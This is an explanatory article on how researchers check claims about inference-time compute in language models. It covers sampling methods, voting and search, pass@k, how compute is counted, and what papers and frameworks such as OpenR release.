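# Reproducing research on inference-time compute: open frameworks, released reasoning data, and what it takes to check a claim

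## What inference-time compute is, and what counts as reproducing a result

Inference-time compute, which many papers call test-time compute, is the computation a trained language model uses while answering a question, rather than during training. Spending more of it often raises a model's score. The model can write out more reasoning before it answers, answer the same question many times and submit one of the answers, or explore several partial solutions and drop the weak ones. Since late 2024, companies and academic groups have published many claims that a given amount of extra compute raises accuracy by a given amount, and other groups have tried to check them. Checking is difficult because each claim concerns a whole procedure, not just a model, and because people use the word "reproduce" for several different activities.

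### Tokens, temperature and reasoning traces

A language model writes text in tokens, which are short strings of characters: a common word, or a piece of a rarer one. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. A setting called the sampling temperature, $T$, controls how far the draw may stray from the favourite. If token $i$ has score $\ell_i$, its probability is

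$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/T)}.$$

If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being picked over the other at temperature $T=1$, and an 88% chance at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero the top token always wins, which is called greedy decoding. Above zero, the same question can give different answers on different runs, which is why asking more than once can help. The best value depends on the model. *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, a December 2024 write-up from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, uses 0.8 because at 1.0 its small model began producing Chinese characters halfway through a solution.

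A reasoning trace is the written working that a model produces before its final answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, developers usually start with an ordinary model that has learned from a huge volume of human text. They then train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts difficult problems and receives feedback on its solutions. Traces can be very long. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-20b hit a cap of 81,920 tokens in 16% of its responses when run at its highest effort setting on contest mathematics.

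### The test questions

Most of the evidence comes from four sets of questions whose answers a program can mark.

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour contest for which the MAA (Mathematical Association of America) sets 15 questions with whole-number answers from 0 to 999; researchers usually pool a year's two papers into 30.
- MATH-500 is 500 competition problems, the part of the larger MATH test set that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, kept for evaluation after putting the other 4,500 into their training data.
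- GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems of two to eight steps that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, commissioned from human writers; Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing.
- GPQA is 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and most papers use its hardest 198, the Diamond subset, described in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

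A benchmark's size matters because one question on a 30-question AIME is worth 3.3 percentage points. So does its difficulty, because a model that already gets nearly everything right has little room to improve with more compute. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it already considered MATH and GSM8K too easy to tell the best models apart. Replication work still uses both, partly because outsiders often use small models, which have plenty of room to improve. Meta reported 30.6% on MATH for the one-billion-parameter Llama model that Hugging Face started from.

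### Three ways to spend compute on one question

Hariri and colleagues sort the methods by whether the extra computation goes into one answer, many finished answers, or a choice among unfinished ones.

The simplest way to use more inference-time compute is to extend a single answer. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called budget forcing. A reasoning model ends its trace by emitting a special marker. Budget forcing blocks that marker and inserts the word "Wait", so the model has to continue. In the paper's example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2, and is about to stop. After "Wait", it rechecks the word and gets 3. On the 30 AIME questions of 2024, this raised the model's score from 50% to 57%, or two more questions. The gain levelled off at about six forced continuations, and blocking the marker too often sent the model into repetitive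 loops. Hariri and colleagues point out that, with only one answer in progress, a model that misread the question at the start can recover only by catching its own mistake.

The alternative is to generate many complete answers and choose one. Suppose a model answers a contest question five times and gets 204, 113, 204, 72 and 204. A majority vote submits 204. Best-of-N uses a scoring model to rate each solution and submits the one with the highest score, which could be the 113. This helps if 113 is right and 204 is a common mistake, but hurts if the scoring model gives a high score to a well-written wrong solution. Majority voting also requires the program to recognise $1/\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}/3$ as the same answer, so Hugging Face reduced every answer to a standard algebraic form before counting.

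The bottleneck is choosing the correct answer from those a model generates. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 answers to each of 120 contest questions from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model. A single answer was right 75.56% of the time. A vote over all 80 answers was right on 94 questions (78.33%), but at least one of the 80 was correct on 110 questions (91.67%).

A model's partial answers can also be scored and selected before they are finished, and beam search is one way to do this. Lightman and colleagues illustrate step-by-step marking with a problem that asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. A model might propose two opening steps, "the denominator is 3x − 7" and "the denominator is 7 − 3x". A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, might give them 0.9 and 0.1. The software drops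 the second, asks the model for several continuations of the first, scores those, and repeats the process until a solution reaches x = 14. In Hugging Face's tests on MATH-500, beam search with a budget of 4 solutions per problem matched best-of-N with 16. But if wrong scores cause the search to discard every path to the correct answer, further compute cannot recover it.

Systems often combine these methods, for instance by voting over 64 long reasoning traces.

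Whichever method a group uses, the result it reports is normally a scaling curve: accuracy plotted against the amount of inference-time compute spent. Hariri and colleagues write it as

$$G(B) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\xi}\big[U_x(\hat{o}_B(x;\xi))\big],$$

where $x$ is a question, $B$ the budget, $\hat{o}_B$ the answer that the whole procedure submits at that budget, $\xi$ the random choices along the way, and $U_x$ equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nothing in the definition makes the curve go up. One of the earliest published examples goes up and then down. Cobbe and colleagues had a model answer GSM8K questions many times and let a trained scorer pick. Accuracy improved up to 400 answers per question and then fell, which they attributed to the growing chance of turning up a wrong answer that fools the scorer. A bad selection rule can sink the curve much sooner. In the Qwen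 experiment, choosing the answer to which the model itself had assigned the highest average (log) probability per token took accuracy from 75.56% with one answer down to 65.83% with 80.

### The o1 chart

The scaling curve that prompted most of the replication work appeared in OpenAI's announcement of o1 on 12 September 2024. Two scatter plots show o1's accuracy on AIME, measured as the chance that a single answer is right. One plots accuracy against training compute and the other against test-time compute. Accuracy rises steadily in both, and OpenAI's caption describes the improvement as smooth.

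The horizontal axes are logarithmic and carry no numbers, so a reader can see that more compute went with higher accuracy but not how much more, or in what unit. Forethought's essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that each equal step to the right on a log scale multiplies the compute, so a straight line means that compute must grow exponentially to keep accuracy rising at a constant rate. In an earlier experiment that the essay cites, researchers ran ordinary models up to thousands of times per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. Those curves also look nearly straight between about 20% and 80%. The comparison is loose because o1 had to commit to one answer, but it shows that the shape of OpenAI's curve is weak evidence of anything special. Forethought guesses that o1 does beat this brute-force method, but thinks the published data provide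 little evidence either way.

OpenAI gave firmer numbers elsewhere in the announcement, for a single answer and for a majority vote over 64.

| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | GPQA Diamond, one answer | GPQA Diamond, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

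Choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring model raised o1's score on AIME to 93%. Voting alone does not bring GPT-4o up to o1's level, so o1's training did something that repeated sampling cannot. Sampling 64 times as many answers raised o1's score by nine points on AIME but by less than one on GPQA Diamond, so a scaling curve from one benchmark is a poor guide to another. The GPT-4o baseline is also unclear, because OpenAI's main text reports 12% on AIME, which matches neither figure in its appendix.

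OpenAI did not share the "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" it described, or specify how it varied test-time compute to get the dots on the chart. It also hid the raw reasoning traces from users. Outsiders therefore had a striking result on a public exam but no procedure to follow.

Researchers had to guess at what was missing. In *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a "roadmap" for reproducing o1, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) assumed that the model did its thinking through search. Other groups tried tree search or teams of cooperating models. Epoch AI tested whether ordinary prompting would be enough by having GPT-4o spend large numbers of tokens on GPQA through repeated revision and majority voting. The Decoder reported that the extra tokens helped slightly but never brought GPT-4o close to o1-preview. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek-R1 had reached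 o1's level of performance, but that none of the many attempts had openly replicated a clear test-time scaling curve. Their own method, inserting "Wait", involves no search. The two papers thus tried to explain the same chart from incompatible assumptions about what it showed, and the chart alone was not enough to determine which was closer.

### What counts as reproducing a result

Machine-learning researchers have never agreed on how to use the terms "reproducibility" and "replicability." *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) defines reproducibility as a different team getting the results with the original code and data, and replicability as a different team getting the same or congruent results with different code or data. It also notes that earlier papers use the words interchangeably. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) instead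 classifies reproducibility by what the original team shared: only a description, or also the code, the data, or the whole experiment. Sharing more makes it easier to get the same number again, but the number can still be wrong, because rerunning the shared code repeats any errors in it.

For inference-time compute the most useful question is what the checker does over again. There are four possibilities, and they cost very different amounts.

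Re-scoring means marking the original team's released answers again. It needs almost no hardware and catches marking errors and miscounted votes. Released answers also let anyone test a different way of choosing among them, which is partly why Hariri and colleagues published 1,403,520 sampled attempts. But re-scoring cannot show whether a fresh set of answers would have scored as well.

One way to check a reported score is to re-run the released model. The checker downloads the weights, asks the model the same questions under the same settings and compares scores. This requires open weights and enough detail about the prompts and settings to copy the procedure. OpenAI never released o1's weights, so an outsider can at most query the model through the company's service.

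Rebuilding means writing new code for a method from its published description, often on a different model. Hugging Face's December 2024 work was a rebuild, because the Google DeepMind paper that inspired it used closed models and came without code. A successful rebuild is stronger evidence than a successful re-run, since it shows that the method works when someone else implements it. A failed rebuild is harder to interpret. Before adding any search, the Hugging Face team tried to match Meta's 30.6% and scored far too low because of the wording of the prompt. If Meta had not published its own prompt, it would have been natural to conclude that Meta's figure was wrong.

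Retraining tests whether the recipe produces the model. It requires the training data and code as well as the method, and usually a lot of hardware. s1 needed much less hardware than most. Its 1,000 training examples are public, and fine-tuning on them took 26 minutes on 16 high-end graphics processors. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 but not its full implementation details, and the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers the many retraining attempts that followed.

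Each of these checks also needs a standard for "the same result", and Hariri and colleagues distinguish two. Exact replay means getting the identical output, token for token, with the same choices and the same score. Distributional reproducibility means getting a statistically compatible score from an independent re-run. Re-scoring can achieve exact replay, at least when an ordinary program does the marking. Rebuilding and retraining can realistically aim only for distributional reproducibility. A re-run could aim for either, but fixing the seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, does not guarantee exact replay, though people often assume it does. A change in numerical precision, or in which questions the hardware processes together, can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the trace then diverges. This can happen even with greedy decoding,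 which makes no random choices.

Fixing the seed also gives no information about variation, because it repeats one draw. Testing distributional reproducibility requires several draws, a margin stated in advance, and a list of what was free to vary (the questions, the sampled answers, the scoring model, the numerical details). If a paper reports 17 correct answers on AIME 2024 and a re-run of the model gets 16, the re-run has failed to replay the result. Whether the two scores are compatible depends on how much the score varies between runs, which can't be determined from a single published score.

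## Stating the claim: procedure, budget and score

Nobody can check a claim that "model X scores Y% with more compute" unless the whole procedure is written down. For example, Hariri and colleagues scored 78.33% on 120 contest questions by holding a vote over 80 answers to each question, and a full statement of that result has to include many more details. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, and the prompt told it to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. It ran at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, and the software cut off any answer that reached 32,768 tokens. A program submitted the most frequent answer string and broke ties in favor of the answer that came first in a fixed random order. The procedure used no scoring model and no rule for ending the sampling early.

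Changing one of these details can move the score, sometimes by more than the gain that the extra compute is supposed to bring.

### What the procedure has to specify

A model's name is often not enough to identify what was tested. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, is a single download with three effort settings. On 186 contest questions from 2025 and 2026, Hariri and colleagues found that a single answer was correct 32.90% of the time at low effort, 62.80% at medium and 73.03% at high.

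The prompt can also change a baseline's score substantially, as Hugging Face found with Meta's small Llama model, and even careful groups make prompting mistakes. In the 120-question experiment, gpt-oss received the instruction to box its answer in only 80% of its attempts on the AIME questions and in none on the other two contests. The paper discloses this, so readers know that any comparison between gpt-oss and the other models reflects differences in prompts as well as models.

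A paper should report the order in which it applies its decoding settings as well as their values, because two programs with the same settings can keep different tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with k = 3 and p = 0.75. A program that applies top-p first keeps three tokens, because the first two add up to only 0.7, and top-k then removes nothing. A program that applies top-k first drops the fourth token and rescales the others to 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. The first two now add up to 0.78, so top-p drops the third.

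The length cap belongs on the list because an attempt that reaches it ends before the model gives its boxed answer, and the grader marks it wrong. According to *Scorio Math*, the data card for one of the collections that Hariri's group released, gpt-oss-20b at high effort hit its 81,920-token cap in 10% of attempts on AIME 2026 and in 24% on a harder contest. Some of the model's apparent inability on these contests is therefore due to the cap.

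A "majority vote" selection rule usually picks the most frequent answer, even when that answer has fewer than half the votes. A checker also needs to know whether the program merges equivalent answers before counting. If a scoring model selects the answer, the claim should include the model's name, its prompt, and the formula that combines the step scores into one.

A stopping rule ends sampling once the answer looks settled. One published method, Adaptive-Consistency, estimates the probability that the leading answer is the model's most common one. After eight votes for A and two for B, that probability is 96.7%. A system with a 95% threshold stops there, while one with a 99% threshold keeps sampling. Both can be described as sampling "up to 80 answers", so that limit alone doesn't determine how much compute either uses.

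Rules for ties and failures can decide the result. If ties go to the first answer, a vote between two readable answers always returns the first, so it can never beat a single answer. Failures matter even more. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five inexpensive reasoning models write three candidate programs for each of 100 programming tasks, then had the same model read the three and pick one. Accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower than with a single attempt. Most of the loss came from tasks on which the judging step returned no usable choice and the system submitted nothing. When the researchers replayed the same programs and submitted the first non-empty one in those cases, correct submissions rose from 376 to 437 out of 500, which turned the 8.6-point loss into a 3.6-point gain at no extra cost. "Three samples and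 a judge" describes both procedures, so a reader can't tell from it which rule was used.

### Counting the compute

The budget needs a unit and a boundary. Hariri and colleagues set the boundary with a simple sum:

$$C = G + E, \qquad E = S + K + D.$$

$C$ is the total compute, and $G$ is the compute used to write the answers, including any that the system throws away. $E$ is the compute used to evaluate them, and it has three parts. $S$ is for gathering evidence about the answers, for instance by having a scoring model read each one. $K$ is for checking whether to continue, and $D$ is for turning the evidence into one submission. $D$ is close to zero for a vote, but it can be large for a method that compares every pair of answers, since 80 answers make 3,160 pairs.

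A paper that counts only the first term can leave out most of the compute it used. In a hypothetical case, a model with 1 billion parameters writes 32 answers of 1,000 tokens each, and a scoring model with 8 billion parameters reads them all. A common measure of compute is parameters multiplied by tokens; *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) estimates that a model with $P$ parameters uses about $2PT$ operations in a pass over $T$ tokens. If one unit is a billion parameters times a thousand tokens, writing the answers takes 1 × 32 = 32 units and scoring them takes 8 × 32 = 256, for a total of 288. The obvious alternative, a single answer from an 8-billion-parameter model, takes 8 units, so 288 units would be enough for 36 such answers.

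| What the paper counts | Small model, 32 answers, scored | Larger model, one answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Tokens written or read | 64,000 | 1,000 | 64 |
| Parameters × tokens, writing only | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| Parameters × tokens, scoring included | 288 | 8 | 36 |
| The same, with reading at a quarter of the price of writing | 96 | 8 | 12 |

The experiment is the same in every row, but the small model appears to use either 4 or 64 times as much compute as the larger one, depending on the row. The third row is the most favorable to the small model, and published work has often used a similar way of counting. Yang and colleagues tabulated eleven earlier controlled studies of inference-time compute. Seven of them used a model to judge or select answers, and five of those seven left that model's compute out of the budget.

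Parameters times tokens is still a crude count. It omits the prompt, which every model involved has to read. It also weights tokens read and tokens written equally, although a model reads a finished answer in one pass and writes one token at a time. Companies charge less for reading, and the last row of the table reflects this difference. DeepSeek's peak prices in Yang and colleagues' ledger are $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. The count is too high for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters but activates 3.3 billion, so the full parameter count overstates its arithmetic about ninefold. The count also omits the computation needed to attend to earlier text, which grows with length, as well as time and memory. Generating 32 answers in parallel, for example, may take little longer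 than generating one. Hariri and colleagues recommend reporting such quantities separately because no single number captures them all.

Papers also differ in what they count toward the budget. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) counts input and output tokens for every call and adds a separate term for the scoring model. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) includes the scoring tokens but leaves out the program that decides when to stop, describing its overhead as negligible. *CoBa* (2026) reports both total tokens and tokens weighted by parameters, and *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports dollars, with separate prices for input and output. Any of these methods is acceptable if the paper states it. The estimate in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* needs more careful reading because it describes a system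 that uses less compute than the one tested. It counts two branches of a scoring model as 8 billion parameters rather than 14 billion because they could share most of their layers, but the software that produced the results ran them separately.

Equal numbers of answers can hide unequal compute when the answers differ in length, as well as when the scoring model is left out. In Hariri and colleagues' 186-question experiment, gpt-oss-20b wrote an average of 1,781 tokens per answer at low effort and 37,264 at high effort. Eighty high-effort answers therefore used about 21 times as many tokens as 80 low-effort answers, but a chart with the number of answers on its horizontal axis would show the two settings as equal. The 80 low-effort answers took about 142,000 tokens per question, and at least one of them was right on 72.58% of questions. A single high-effort answer took about a quarter as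 many tokens and was right 73.03% of the time, with no need to select among answers.

Reporting a spending cap isn't enough either, because two methods can spend different amounts under the same cap. Yang and colleagues capped two methods at four times the allowance for one answer. On mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.176 per question when it wrote three answers and judged them, and $0.096 when it criticised and revised one.

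A cost in dollars covers everything the user pays for, but it depends on current prices. In the same study, Flash with three answers and a judge solved 52 of 60 mathematics problems at that $0.176 per question, while Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 5.5, answering once, solved 57 for $0.103, so Flash was both more expensive and less accurate. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, which is about half as much, Flash cost $0.088 per question, making it cheaper than Opus but still less accurate. Anyone who re-runs the experiment next year will find different prices, so a paper that reports dollars should also give token counts.

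*Reproduce the inference time scaling exp*, a blog post from December 2024, repeated on a small scale the voting and best-of-N parts of Hugging Face's work on MATH-500, using Llama and Qwen models of several sizes. It then replotted the Qwen results against estimated arithmetic operations. For voting over $N$ answers, the estimate is the operations needed to read the prompt once plus $N$ times the operations needed to write an answer. Weighted best-of-N, which sums the scores of identical answers and submits the answer with the highest total, requires a further $N$ passes by the scoring model, here one built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

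Smaller models still gained more from extra answers than larger ones. For Qwen, though, voting and weighted best-of-N reached similar accuracy, so voting was sometimes slightly more efficient after counting the scoring passes. A larger model could also be more accurate than a heavily sampled small one with the same number of operations or fewer. The post gives charts rather than tables, estimates operations from formulas, and doesn't cover beam search, which produced Hugging Face's stronger results. It doesn't refute those results, but it shows that the choice of horizontal axis can change which model looks more efficient.

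### Pass@k: whether a right answer is there at all

The vertical axis is just as easy to misread. Many papers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. This does not measure whether the system can identify the correct attempt.

Researchers usually estimate it from a larger pool. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a question and $c$ of them are correct, the standard estimator, which Hugging Face's write-up traces to OpenAI's Codex paper, is

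$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over all the questions. The bottom of the fraction counts the ways to draw $k$ attempts from the pool, and the top counts the draws that contain only wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 8 of 80 attempts, or 10% of the time. The fraction of ten-attempt sets with no correct answer is $\binom{72}{10}/\binom{80}{10} \approx 0.33$, so pass@10 is about 67%. This estimate is unbiased because it averages over every possible set of ten attempts, each of which is a fair sample of ten. Putting the observed 10% straight into $1-(1-0.1)^{10}$ gives 65%. That method gives results that are too low on average, because overestimating the true rate raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

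A majority vote on the same question could consistently fail. If 24 of the 80 attempts share one wrong answer, that answer beats the correct one 24 to 8. Drawing more attempts makes this failure more likely, while pass@k approaches 100%.

Multiple-choice tests inflate the measure further. On a four-option question like those in GPQA, blind guessing has a pass@10 of 94%.

Pass@k can also be a poor basis for ranking models. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven models on AIME and found that rankings by pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8 often did not converge to the order obtained from 80 attempts per question. That reference order ranks models by average accuracy, so part of the disagreement arises because pass@k measures something else.

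### One set of answers, several scores

Hariri and colleagues compared these measures on 120 questions, 30 each from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two university-run contests, HMMT and BrUMO. They collected 80 answers per question from each of 20 model configurations, 192,000 in all. The median configuration's pass@k rose from 56.49% with one answer to 82.08% with 80, but it got only 15.00% of the questions right on all 80 attempts.

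Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking was the strongest of the 20 models on single answers. It got 52 of the 120 questions right on every attempt and 10 wrong on every attempt, so a selection rule could affect only the other 58.

| How the system chooses among 80 answers | Score | Right, of 120 | Right, of the 58 in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (same as one answer) | 75.56% | 90.7 on average | 38.7 on average |
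| Majority vote | 78.33% | 94 | 42 |
| Highest total log-probability | 77.50% | 93 | 41 |
| Highest mean log-probability per token | 65.83% | 79 | 27 |
| Scoring model that sees the official answer | 89.17% | 107 | 55 |
| At least one answer is right (pass@80) | 91.67% | 110 | 58 |

The 75.56% score supports the claim that the model, under one prompt and one set of decoding settings, answers about three in four questions of this kind correctly on a single attempt. The 78.33% score is for a system that uses 80 times as much compute for generation and gets about three more questions right. That margin is small enough that a checker should ask whether chance explains it.

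A correct answer was among the 80 samples for 110 questions, so 91.67% is the highest score that any rule for picking one of these answers could reach. That figure doesn't support a claim of "91.67% accuracy with 80 samples", because no system submitted those answers. Even the scoring model that was given the official solutions got three fewer questions right. Rankings also change with the measure. At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b had a pass@80 of 93.33%, higher than Qwen's, although its single answers were right only 63.65% of the time.

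How far a system falls below the pass@k ceiling depends on what it can check. In Yang and colleagues' programming tasks, each problem came with a few public examples, and a program could run every candidate on them. Using the results to choose a candidate delivered a correct program in 453 of the 457 cases where at least one candidate was correct. For a task like that, pass@k comes close to what a user would get, but contest mathematics has no equivalent check.

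The 65.83% from choosing by mean log-probability is the figure most open to misuse. It is worse than picking at random, but it doesn't show that more sampling hurts or that the model's probabilities carry no information about correctness. Selecting by total log-probability, from the same recorded numbers, scored 77.50%. Every extra token lowers the total, while the mean corrects for length. If a paper said only "we chose the most confident answer", a checker would have to guess which method it used, and the two scores are almost 12 points apart.

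### What the released answers let others test

Hariri's group released its 1,403,520 attempts in three collections, always with 80 answers per question for each model configuration.

| Collection | Model configurations | Questions | Attempts | Scores and signals stored with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics, 2024–25 | 20 | 120 | 192,000 | Probability and rank of each chosen token; a score from a model that saw the official answer |
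| Contest mathematics, 2025–26 | 4 | 186 | 59,520 | The same, plus up to 20 alternative tokens at every position and a score from a model that did not see the official answer |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level multiple choice) | 4 | 3,600 | 1,152,000 | Scores with and without the official answer |

The group's vote matched answers by their exact text, so an outsider could merge equivalent expressions and check whether the score rises from 94 questions to 96. Someone with a new confidence measure can compute it from the stored token probabilities and compare it with voting on the same set of answers, so sampling luck can't explain any difference. Readers can also recompute pass@k for any k up to 80.

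*Scorio Math* lists several flaws in the stored scores. When the group had its reference-free scoring model rate identical text twice, the two ratings differed by a median of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by as much as 0.80. The other scoring model could read only 32,000 tokens, so it scored 8,750 attempts from shortened text, and the data do not flag which ones. Both scoring models were given only the final message from gpt-oss but the full working from Qwen, which makes comparisons between gpt-oss and Qwen scores less reliable.

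Researchers cannot use the collection to test changes to how answers are generated. A different prompt or temperature would have produced other answers, and beam search would have abandoned some of these partway through, so testing any of these changes requires running a model again. Reusable answers also make it easy to try many selection rules, and someone who tries a hundred on the same 120 questions will probably find one that beats the vote by luck. Hariri and colleagues therefore require researchers to fix a rule's adjustable settings on separate data before they look at the test scores.

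## What has to be released, and what has been

Each item a research group might publish, such as the answers that Hariri and colleagues released, lets outsiders settle some questions but not others. An outsider who has a model's weights can run the model but can't tell from them how it became good at mathematics. Training data can show whether the test questions leaked into it, but not whether the reported score is right.

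### What each item lets an outsider check

| Released item | What an outsider can check | What stays unknown without other items |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Whether the numbers agree with each other; whether the method works when someone else writes the code | Whether the reported score is right |
| Paid access to the model | Whether the current version scores about the same | Whether it is still the model in the paper, since the provider can change it |
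| Weights | The score on the same questions, on new ones, and with more or less compute | Where the model's ability came from |
| Evaluation code | The exact prompts, answer extraction and marking | Whether the model really produced the reported answers |
| Raw outputs | Marking errors, miscounted votes, other selection rules | Whether fresh answers would score as well |
| Software environment | Whether a different engine or library version explains a different score | Everything else about the result |
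| Training data | Whether it contains the test questions | Whether this data produced this model |
| Data-generation code | How the group made and filtered its examples | Whether the examples improve a model |
| Training recipe (code and settings) | Whether the described training is possible and complete | Whether it gives the same model, which takes the data and the hardware |
| Intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Which stage of training produced a gain | Why that stage helped |

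These items are more useful together. Suppose an outsider downloads a model, runs it on the same test and scores five points below the paper. If only the weights were released, the cause could be the prompt, the marking program, the engine, random variation in sampling or a mistake in the paper. Evaluation code rules out the first two explanations, and a record of the software environment rules out the third. The original raw outputs show which questions came out differently, which often indicates the cause.

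Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, moved one model's GSM8K score by 16.6 points just by changing the engine. The engine is easy to overlook because it seems only to run the model. They also surveyed how often researchers release enough information for outsiders to rule out such an effect.

### What most papers provide

Pape and colleagues started with more than 35,000 papers published from 2023 to 2025 at five leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword filter and then a language model picked out 9,018 papers whose authors had run open-weight text models on their own machines. The language model then searched each paper for a link to code and the name of an engine, and a program checked the GitHub repositories for files listing the software the code needs.

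Of the 9,018 papers, 6,761 (75.0%) linked to code or a project page, and 6,098 of these links led straight to GitHub. Of those GitHub repositories, 460 had disappeared, were empty, or held only documentation. Another 1,778 held code but no list of the software it needs, which left 3,860 with both. Pape and colleagues put this at about 63% of the GitHub repositories. It is 68% of the repositories that contain any code, and 43% of all the papers.

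| What an outsider finds | Papers | Share of 9,018 |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub, with a list of the software it needs | 3,860 | 42.8% |
| Code on GitHub, without such a list | 1,778 | 19.7% |
| A link to another site, which the survey did not inspect | 663 | 7.4% |
| No working code, but the paper names the engine | 1,000 | 11.1% |
| No working code, and the paper does not name the engine | 1,717 | 19.0% |

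The last two rows combine papers that gave no link with papers whose repository was empty or missing. Of the 2,257 papers without a link, 820 (36%) named the engine, most often Hugging Face's Transformers library (322) or vLLM (150). Of the 460 with an empty or missing repository, 180 (39%) named the engine.

The 43% is a generous estimate of how many papers an outsider could re-run on the original software. If a file names a library without its version, someone installing it a year later will get whatever version is current then, which may behave differently. The survey also counted files without testing whether the code runs. Some of the 663 uninspected links could lead to complete environments, but even if all of them did, the share would rise only to about half.

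Pape and colleagues recommend that researchers who run models themselves report the engine and its version, the exact copy of the model and its numerical precision, the hardware, the decoding settings and how they handled the prompt template. They also ask for the score on every question, which lets readers compare two methods question by question if both answered the same ones. In their survey, they didn't count how many papers publish raw outputs, training data or checkpoints.

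### OpenR: an early open framework

In October 2024, about a month after OpenAI announced o1, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) published *OpenR*, a framework meant to reproduce o1's abilities. The framework is a set of programs that together cover every stage from making training data to answering test questions. The team, like several others at the time, assumed that o1 depended on step-by-step scoring and search.

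The first part of the framework makes step-level training data. A process reward model needs examples of good and bad steps, and paying people to label them is expensive. Wang and colleagues adapted a published method, OmegaPRM, that uses the language model itself. Suppose a model writes an eight-step solution that ends in the wrong answer. The program cuts the solution off after step 4 and has the model finish it several times. If some of the completions reach the right answer, the first four steps probably contain no fatal mistake. The program then tries cutting after step 6, where no completion succeeds, and after step 5, where some do, so it marks step 6 as the first error. This takes three cuts, while testing every step in turn could take up to eight. The labels are imperfect, because a model can recover from a wrong step by luck or fail after a sound one.

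This produced more than 500,000 examples, about 150,000 of which remained after cleaning. The group combined these with two existing collections, one labelled by people and one by a program, to train a 7-billion-parameter scoring model called Math-psa. After each step, the model predicts a plus or a minus, and the probability of a plus is the step's score.

In one of their examples, Math-psa scores a wrong solution. The problem gives a cubic function f whose roots add up to 49 and asks for the sum of the roots of f(x + 5). Moving the curve five units left lowers each of the three roots by 5, so the answer is 34. The wrong solution claims that the shift leaves the sum unchanged and answers 49.

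| Step of the wrong solution | Math-psa | Math-Shepherd (an earlier scoring model) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans to relate the two sets of roots | 0.905 | 0.810 |
| 2. Finds that the roots of f sum to 49 | 0.706 | 0.715 |
| 3. Claims that the shift does not change the sum | 0.593 | 0.788 |
| 4. Answers 49 | 0.182 | 0.665 |

OpenR scores a solution by either its lowest or its last step score. Here both rules give 0.182 for Math-psa and 0.665 for Math-Shepherd, so Math-psa is much more likely to reject the solution in favor of a correct one. The group chose this single example, and it is weak evidence of how often either model is right.

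The third part trains the language model by reinforcement learning, with the step scores as rewards, using one of two standard algorithms: PPO, or GRPO, a variant of PPO that needs less compute. The last part produces answers at test time by majority vote, best-of-N, weighted best-of-N or beam search. The code also includes a more elaborate tree search.

Wang and colleagues reported that the scoring model and guided search together improved performance on MATH-500 by "approximately 10%". Best-of-N and beam search both beat majority voting, more clearly at larger budgets. Best-of-N did better than beam search at small budgets, but beam search matched or beat it at large ones. This agrees with the later Hugging Face work, in which beam search was also the stronger method.

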